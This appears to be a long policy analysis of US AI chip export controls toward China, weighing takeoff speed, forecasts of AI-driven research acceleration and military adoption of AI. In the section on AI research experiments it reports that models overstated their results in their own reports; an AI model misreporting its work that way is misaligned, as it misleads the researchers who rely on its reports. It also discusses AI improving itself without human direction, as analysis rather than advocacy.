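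The argument never depended on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers won over by the disappointing GPT-5 might not have understood the thesis. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI to keep improving quickly but still thought that people and organisations would set the pace of change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients won't benefit much sooner unless clinical trials, which take years, also get faster.

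Mallaby's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* says that before a company can use a powerful model, it must settle whether its customers agree to let an AI have their data, who is liable if something goes wrong, and where the data centres and electricity will come from. Mallaby calls it a delusion to believe that a clever enough model would work out its own way into every company and army. That belief is the most important challenge to the comparison with electricity, because an AI agent might redesign the factory around itself, which an electric motor could not do.

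The argument from slow institutions is persuasive for hospitals, banks and most of an army, but weak for users who have no regulator, customers or lawyers to satisfy. A criminal can use a model that finds holes in software without waiting for approval, and Mallaby himself fears that Anthropic's Mythos, which has this skill, could do enormous damage in the wrong hands. So AI could change the economy slowly and still be "spiky" enough to be dangerous.

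### Copies, leaks and cheaper methods

Other critics accept that advanced AI may be dangerous but doubt that withholding hardware can keep others from getting it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons. Smugglers have found buyers and routes faster than officials can block them. Developers increasingly improve their models through better methods instead of more computing power, as DeepSeek did. Smaller models, which don't need the best chips, become more valuable as companies adopt them for particular jobs.

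The record since 2022 gives this some support. Lawfare, which publishes on national security law, argues that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. It cites traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had less than 2% of that traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures show a large change in what developers choose, but a cheap model can be popular without being the best. They also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

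A narrowing gap also doesn't show what would have happened without the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese labs work on efficiency partly because the controls leave them short of chips. With more chips, those labs could have applied the same methods to larger models, as Amodei argued about DeepSeek. Chatham House does not address this argument.

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, is more moderate. He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and he would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. His conclusion is sensible if the competition will go on for decades. But a delay would be enough for the lab head who told Mallaby that the controls had to work for only three or four years.

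Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to add controls rather than sell freely. These would include limits on the computing power available for training, rules on who may run a model and at what scale, and identity checks for customers who reach frontier systems through the cloud. Chatham House's doubts about chip controls are a reason to restrict AI in more ways, and they support selling only if the added controls would fail too.

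### Keeping customers dependent

David Sacks and Nvidia argue that selling chips is itself a way to keep power over the buyer. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia would profit from this policy, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

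The argument builds on the objection that controls push customers to Huawei. Ding told Wang that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, partly because they already use CUDA, the software that goes with them. If they can buy only from Huawei, he expects Nvidia to gradually lose that advantage.

This argument is in some tension with the claim that controls are futile. According to Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), Huang believes both that China can use its other advantages to assemble enough computing power despite the controls, and that the controls will make American companies lose their dominance. But selling chips to China gives America little leverage if China can manage without them, and withholding them works if it can't. The two claims can be reconciled only by timing, because China needs the chips now but would learn to do without them sooner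 if America cut it off.

How much sooner is the crux, and an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group helps to show why. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. One scenario has Washington strictly enforce its controls, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The other has it let Chinese companies rent American computing power through American cloud companies. These are the estimated American advantages in 2030:

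| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese chipmaking, strict controls leave the United States further ahead whether China's chipmaking succeeds or grows slowly. But the dependence argument holds that policy determines which of these happens. In the extreme case, controls guarantee China's success and trade guarantees slow growth. The United States then leads 5 to 1 under either policy, but with trade it also has the revenue and the power to cut China off.

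That is a tie even on the most favourable assumption, and strict controls would still give the larger lead in the meantime (12 to 1 in 2027, compared with 7 to 1). The assumption is also doubtful, since Beijing has made its companies buy from Huawei even when Nvidia's chips were available. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

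The argument for selling is stronger outside China. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, as Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes. A country that might otherwise buy from Huawei could become a lasting customer for American chips, software and security standards. Washington can pursue such customers without selling to China, although Huawei will be a tougher competitor abroad if it grows rich at home.

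### The Brookings argument, step by step

Several of these strands come together in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a commentary that Mark MacCarthy published in February. It is useful because, unlike most writing on this side, it says when denial would be right. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Export controls have to balance the advantage they protect against the damage they do to other interests, such as American companies' position in world markets.
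2. A blockade on the best chips might make sense if superintelligence were very close and only those chips could produce it. Delaying China by a few years would then give America a permanent lead.
3. Superintelligence doesn't look close, because scaling (making models better with more data, larger networks and more computing power) "seems to have hit a wall".
4. Without that justification, controls shut American suppliers out of the top of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs, while Chinese companies build good models anyway.
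5. Selling the H200 under conditions is therefore the right direction. The conditions include checks on customers and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

The third step is wrong, because AI progress sped up in 2026. Within two months of the commentary, the Mythos model had alarmed the Trump administration, which until then had wanted as little regulation as possible. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that by December, the National Security Agency and major technology companies were urging organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. Even in February, one piece of MacCarthy's evidence counted against this step. He took improvements in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a sign that future progress would come from useful applications. But programming is a large part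 of AI research, so a better programming tool can also help researchers build better models faster.

Because that step fails, MacCarthy has no reason for saying that superintelligence isn't imminent, though the failure doesn't show that it is. A defender could turn to Kapoor and colleagues, who expect AI to improve rapidly but its effects to come slowly. The condition would then have to change from "superintelligence is not close" to "even very capable AI will not quickly give one country a decisive lead", which is a claim about institutions and armies as much as about models.

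The second step also requires that only America have the necessary chips, a condition that doesn't depend on the pace of progress. MacCarthy notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a model with strong coding skills, entirely on Chinese chips. That counts against a blockade, though one good model doesn't prove that China can make enough chips for the far larger projects McGuire expects.

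The losses in the fourth step also occur whether or not AI is advancing quickly. American companies lose Chinese sales, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers. These losses raise the threshold, but they aren't evidence that p is below it.

MacCarthy's argument had a gap even before progress accelerated. He treats superintelligence as the justification for strict controls, which would lose most of their point without it. But McGuire and Mast want to keep chips from China for ordinary military reasons. And by MacCarthy's own account of the 2022 controls, which he takes from the historian Chris Miller, officials had concluded that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence", which they could believe without expecting superintelligence.

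### What would justify denial

MacCarthy's test is clear in principle but hard to apply. He doesn't say how anyone would recognise that superintelligence was imminent. His other condition for stopping sales is that only America has the necessary chips, and selling by default makes that condition harder to meet with every shipment.

Lawfare accepts export controls under a more concrete condition. It says they could be justifiable for a model as good at hacking as Mythos, because a hostile state or group might use it against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. These controls would apply to the model rather than to chips, but Lawfare cites the chip controls as a warning of how such a policy can go wrong.

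Kapoor and colleagues come closest to naming an indicator. They test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, where answers can't be checked automatically, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly for early warning of self-improvement. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But the researchers don't tie success on these tests to any change in export policy. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and their main proposal is to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

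In his interview with Wang, Ding doesn't say when he would support denial. He says that if AI became "very transformative", he would want cooperation with China on safety. In his statement to the Senate, Huang promises to comply with whatever the government decides, but doesn't say what evidence would make him favour tighter controls. Sacks's remark about Huawei's chips being everywhere within five years offers a way to judge whether denial has failed, but not when to begin it.

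Mallaby would relax the controls somewhat if Beijing agreed to help stop dangerous AI from spreading to others, though he doesn't object to the controls as such and rejects Nvidia's case against them. He also suggests that a more equal balance might be safer, since the only country to use atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them. But that is a single case, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba after the monopoly had ended.

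### Whether the default acts too late

Advocates of denial object to waiting until the danger is obvious. Rhodium Group describes the view, held by Anthropic and many others, that America has a limited time, perhaps only months, to use its lead in computing power before AI can build its own successors without human help. On this view, a government that kept selling chips until the danger was obvious would have supplied its rival with them during those months.

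One objection to selling and spreading by default concerns what happens if the general-purpose technology view is wrong. Replying that such technologies take decades to change the balance of power, which leaves time to react, doesn't address the objection because it assumes the view is right. The early warnings that Kapoor and colleagues want are a better answer. They would be enough if the government could respond quickly. But a ban on chip sales takes years to have its full effect, and a successful test might come only months before the event it was meant to predict.

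A more promising reply is to spread AI in ways a government can reverse. When Washington told Anthropic in June 2026 not to provide Mythos to foreigners, the company cut off every user. It could do so because its customers only rent access. Rented chips offer some of the same control, since an American cloud company can stop serving a Chinese customer on the day the government orders it to. The customer would keep any model it had already trained but couldn't use the chips to train another. This is an argument against the November rule on renting, though it doesn't support shipping H200s to China.

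Defenders of diffusion can also point out that cooperation can come too late. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls have blocked progress on international safety rules, and that a China convinced it was about to lose the race might attack data centres or move against Taiwan. Ding points to the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists could share nuclear safety techniques only where they had already built up trust. He therefore wants the United States and China to establish such contacts before a crisis. These harms from early denial belong in C1, and they would be largest if AI turned out to be very powerful, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

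Selling by default is hardest to defend for chipmaking machines. A factory can use a lithography machine for years, and no one can take back the knowledge its engineers gain from it. The dependence argument itself gives a reason to withhold the machines, because China will need Nvidia's chips only as long as it can't make good ones of its own. Someone who takes Sacks's reasoning seriously could therefore want to sell China chips but not the machines that make them.

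## Disagreement over how fast AI will advance

A government that wants to restrict China's AI development has to choose whether to withhold computing time, chips or chipmaking machines. The choice depends partly on when it expects takeoff to begin, because some of these controls take years to work. The speed of takeoff also matters, because it determines how much a short lead is worth and therefore the size of C2, the loss from having helped a rival.

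### Which controls could act in time

A ban on renting out computing time takes effect the same day, but a ban on finished chips takes longer. A Chinese lab might need six to twelve months to buy and install a large batch of chips, and another six to eighteen to build a model with them. A chip ban therefore takes a year or two to change what the lab can train, but less time to limit how many users it can serve.

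A ban on chipmaking machines is slower still. The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, and the effect on Chinese chips became obvious only around 2023. A new ban at the end of 2026 would probably start to reduce chip production around 2030 and affect AI models a year or two later. (Cutting off servicing should work faster.)

| Control imposed at the end of 2026 | Takeoff in 2027 | Takeoff in 2029 | Takeoff in 2035 |
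|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing time | In time | In time | In time, but China may no longer need it |
| Finished chips | Mostly too late | In time | In time, unless China makes enough of its own |
| Chipmaking machines | Too late | Mostly too late | In time, unless China makes good ones itself |

The decision rule can include this timing. Let q be the chance that a control takes effect before takeoff. The control then prevents an expected loss of only q × C2, and the threshold becomes C1 / (C1 + q × C2). Suppose C2 is four times C1, and an analyst thinks a chip ban has a 75% chance of taking effect before takeoff, but a ban on machines has only a 25% chance. The thresholds are then 25% for chips and 50% for machines. If the analyst gives the superweapon view a probability of 40%, they should block chip sales and allow machine sales. The dependence argument supports the opposite policy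 of selling China the chips and withholding the machines.

So someone who supports the MATCH Act because of takeoff, rather than for ordinary military reasons, has to think there is a good chance takeoff won't come before the 2030s.

The lag argument is not enough to rule out hardware controls in general. Controls might come too late if takeoff is near, and if AI advances slowly, what counts is who uses it well. But takeoff could also come at some point in between, when controls adopted now would have had time to work and China might still be short of chips. A chip ban could still do some good even if it came after takeoff began, because labs would need chips to run AI researchers and their experiments for as long as the takeoff lasted.

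### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released an unusually direct measure of the pace of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each piece of text from what came before. To measure the loss, researchers show the model text that it has never seen, note the probability p that it gave to each piece that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

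loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that an unreleased model has reached 0.732.

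In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, and the fit left out the one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown, because each further fall of the same size requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor.

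Someone who expects a fast takeoff can see this as the start of AI improving AI. Pachocki is slightly more cautious, but he thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027.

A more ordinary explanation comes from the pseudonymous gw (2026), who points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the human ideas it had saved up and then used computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

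The older part of the record makes gw's explanation more plausible. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's slow trend therefore combines one early drop with a long period of little change, after which any renewed improvement looks dramatic. The same article mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The test sample was small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces partway through the period.

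Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend and two such indexes did not. On 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains the gap, a sevenfold speed-up in loss should not be treated as a sevenfold speed-up in AI.

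Hardly anyone had said in advance which loss figures would count as evidence for or against a fast takeoff. The closest to a prediction was the Brookings claim, published in February 2026, that scaling had "hit a wall". This fairly described OpenAI's pretraining over the previous three years, but METR dates the break in the trend to that same month, so the claim failed as a forecast almost at once.

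Pachocki predicts that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.70 to 0.68. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in roughly two and a half to four months at the new rate of decline, or one and a half to two and a half years at the old one. gw's account implies that the loss should fall more slowly once the saved-up ideas run out, whereas AI-driven research should keep it falling at the same rate or faster. If OpenAI keeps publishing its losses, those from 2027 could therefore distinguish the two explanations much better than those from 2026.

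### A factor of two at Anthropic

Loss data can't show who or what caused the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to find out from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

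They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

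Outsiders cannot check that last figure because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

This result, unlike OpenAI's loss record, can be compared with a standard written beforehand. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided the cause is plausibly AI doing the research and not, for instance, more computing power. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, quotes this definition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

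Anthropic and METR had much the same numbers. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used the private version of the same report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. A measurement that could easily be 1.5 or 2.8 cannot settle whether the speed-up has reached a threshold of exactly 2. A government that tied its export policy to such an indicator would have the same problem.

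In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepts that AI progress has sped up but doubts that AI itself is the cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. If AI were driving a second acceleration, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

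Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this argument. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. One would expect this pattern if the gains came from a particular kind of training and were largest on the tasks it covered.

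METR agrees that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the dispute is mainly about what has kept it going. The late arrival of one technique would not easily explain a second doubling at either company.

### From faster research to takeoff

Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't obviously lead to a takeoff. Cotra calculates how much AI must already be helping. Overall capability grows through more computing power for training and better methods. If only the methods speed up, their growth rate must more than double for the overall rate to double. If methods used to grow at rate g and computing power grows at rate c, methods must now grow at 2(g + c) − c, or 2g + c. That is 2.5 times their old rate if c is half of g, and 3 times if the two are equal.

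Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a twofold to threefold improvement takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra also accounts for ideas getting harder to find and estimates today's figure at about ten, though she calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra writes that if the gains keep compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

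Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. For that to happen, better AI must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must produce much more research despite limited computing power for experiments, and the research must produce much better AI. METR's report mainly supports the first of these steps. It also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would block any speed-up, but such a shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson concludes that whether progress would accelerate to superintelligence "could go either way".

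The two halves of his answer affect different terms in the threshold. An earlier date for automated research lowers q, the chance that a slow control takes effect in time, while a higher chance of runaway progress raises C2 by making a lead more valuable. METR's report is therefore a stronger reason to prefer quick controls to slow ones than to favour denial in general.

If computing power limits automated research, takeoff will be slower, but the country with more chips will gain more from that research. An analyst can therefore doubt a sudden takeoff and still value chip controls highly.

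One technical objection is that some new methods help only in very large training runs, so progress might slow down if AI greatly increased the number of researchers but not the number of chips. Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), agrees in principle but expects the effect to be small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

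### AI in the researcher's chair

AI working on its own failed in two other experiments. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

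In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

People who expect a slow takeoff would argue that these experiments tested the most important part of research: having a good idea and knowing whether it worked. If AI systems can do engineering work tirelessly but exaggerate their findings, a lab still needs people to choose the questions and check the answers, and this human work limits how fast research can go. The exaggeration matters because uncaught errors would accumulate if each generation of AI built on the last.

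Someone who expects a fast takeoff will point out that the agents could not have done all of the engineering a year or two earlier, and that engineering takes up much of a human researcher's time. Models that fail Epoch AI's test can still speed up a company's research, as METR thinks they have at Anthropic. On this view, the figure will keep rising from 15%, and the main question is how quickly it will reach 100%.

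Both interpretations are reasonable. The studies covered only two research questions and one training method, so they cannot show how often agents would succeed across the whole field. Each study had a clear standard for success, either matching the human method or satisfying the original researchers, but neither side had agreed to change its mind if the agents met it. Kapoor and colleagues do treat tests of open-ended research as an early warning, so they would have to count it as evidence against their own view if experts began to accept the agents' work. Believers in a fast takeoff have not said what result, such as a certain number of failed rounds, would make them expect a slower one.

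### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, comes closest to having such a record. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many testable predictions in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the figure was about 75%.

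The group's forecasts have moved a good deal. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the group changed its forecasts only slightly, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

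METR's report then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

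Within a few months, forecasters who had found AI progress running behind their own scenario concluded that it was ahead on the measure that mattered most. They deserve credit for publishing both results, but the change shows the risk of basing policy on a median date. In August, a ban on chips looked as though it would have time to work, but by November, based on the same group's numbers, it might not, and a ban on machines almost certainly would not.

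In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks self-improving AI may be less than a year away. He stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project, but he expects full automation to double or triple the speed of progress even if the acceleration never becomes self-sustaining. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

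These forecasts disagree less than they appear to, because they are about different things. A superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 and hospitals could still take twenty years to reorganise around AI. The main dispute is over whether such a researcher would quickly produce technology, such as weapons or cyberattacks, that could be used without waiting for institutions like hospitals to change. Most of the people who forecast 2027 were also reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

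### What governments have stated and what others infer

Heads of government have often commented on AI in recent months, but rarely on how fast it will advance. On 14 September, Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 29 September, he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House presents as the start of a new era (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). The same day, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

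Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

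These remarks are about danger and regulation. They do not include a forecast of when AI will surpass people or how quickly it would then improve, and a new name for the technology is not one either. Trump's decisions on chips for China are not good evidence of what he expects either. His administration approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers, which might suggest that he expects a slow takeoff, but its November rule against renting the latest chips to them abroad might suggest the opposite. Both decisions have other possible explanations, including pressure from chip companies and negotiations with Beijing.

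The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has been more direct. In a statement published by his office on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. This is a view about takeoff, although "could" and "near" make it imprecise. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to seek this agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, the negotiations would take place in the same year as the event they are meant to govern. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. This may mean that he isn't in a hurry, or just that he thinks a national law would achieve little by itself.

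China's published plans are mostly about adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The leadership has also shown interest in frontier research. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software, while also stressing practical applications.

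None of these documents gives a date for AI that surpasses people or indicates whether Beijing expects AI to improve itself. Chan therefore infers from what Chinese policymakers fund and promote that they care more about using AI than about reaching AGI. The inference is reasonable, but a country short of advanced chips has good reason to emphasise applications whatever it expects from frontier AI. An American official who reads the adoption targets as proof that China isn't racing could be mistaking an effect of the chip controls for a belief about takeoff.

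## Disagreement over whether AI converts into military power

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, nobody could say how soon an army could use its inventions. That depends on military convertibility, which fast progress in AI doesn't guarantee. Armies may fail to absorb models that improve every month, but even slow progress may be enough to change one kind of warfare.

| | Armed forces can use a lead quickly | Armed forces absorb a lead slowly |
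|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | One state may gain decisive power within months | Labs have extraordinary models while armies are still testing much older ones |
| Slow AI progress | One field, such as cyber operations, changes while most of war stays the same | Power shifts over decades, as it did with electricity |

The right policy depends on how quickly and how widely AI changes military power. If AI improves fast but armies absorb it slowly, a lead of a few months in models helps little in a war, and chip controls help only if they preserve the lead for years. If AI changes only one military field, a government can restrict the models that are dangerous in that field and keep selling most other AI.

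How easily AI converts into military power also depends on the use, so a single estimate can mislead. Hacking software needs no factory, but a drone swarm needs batteries, motors, trained crews and someone to keep it from hitting friendly aircraft.

### From a capable model to an advantage

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to show how many things must go right before a good AI model makes an army stronger. Steckler served as an Army aviation officer, and several of his examples come from programmes he saw or from people who ran them.

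To gain military power from AI, an army first needs access to the models. Private companies own the best ones and may object to how soldiers use them. Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran at the time.

The model then has to work on military equipment. A small drone can't carry a large computer, and the best object-detection models that fit on such a drone perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

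Testing expensive systems takes years. The US Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but didn't clear it for operations until 2019. It decided to retire the aircraft in 2024.

Troops also need doctrine (agreed ways of fighting) and training, or they won't trust the technology they receive. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The US Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that were slow to launch and couldn't handle the weather the Apaches flew in. Some units left the drones behind when they went to war.

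Converting AI into military power also depends on supplying enough autonomous weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator, promising thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline, most of them Switchblade drones costing about $100,000 each. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and most of its expendable ones cost less than $1,000.

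Even a force with plenty of working drones may have to wait for a human to approve each attack. Pilots told Steckler they had waited five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

Finally, opponents adapt to military AI. American marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by disguising themselves as trees or hiding under cardboard boxes. Russia and Ukraine use inflatable decoys and heat-masking cloaks, and China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare".

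These delays do not cancel a lead by themselves. If two countries take equally long to put a model into service, the one that was six months ahead in the laboratory is still six months ahead in the field. What matters is the difference between them:

lead in the field = lead in models + (rival's adoption time − own adoption time)

Suppose the United States is six months ahead in models but takes three years to adopt them, while China takes two. China would then be six months ahead in the field. (The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out countermeasures, which a long delay gives the opponent time to prepare.)

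Steckler thinks a war with a power like China would remove most of the barriers. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But building factories and training units takes time even in an emergency, so he warns that a country that waits for war to begin may change too late.

His account probably overstates the delay for AI in general, since drones are among the hardest cases, and even they can sometimes be fielded quickly. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a contract for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design. American forces were using it against Iran within a year.

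### Who can absorb a new technology

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, thinks that when AI fails to become military power, the usual reason is organisational. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies his adoption-capacity theory to AI. According to this theory, how fast a military innovation spreads, and how it affects the balance of power, depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. An innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive and only militaries want it, or if it challenges a force's idea of its main task or threatens its leaders.

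Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at using battleships and wanted planes mainly to spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed.

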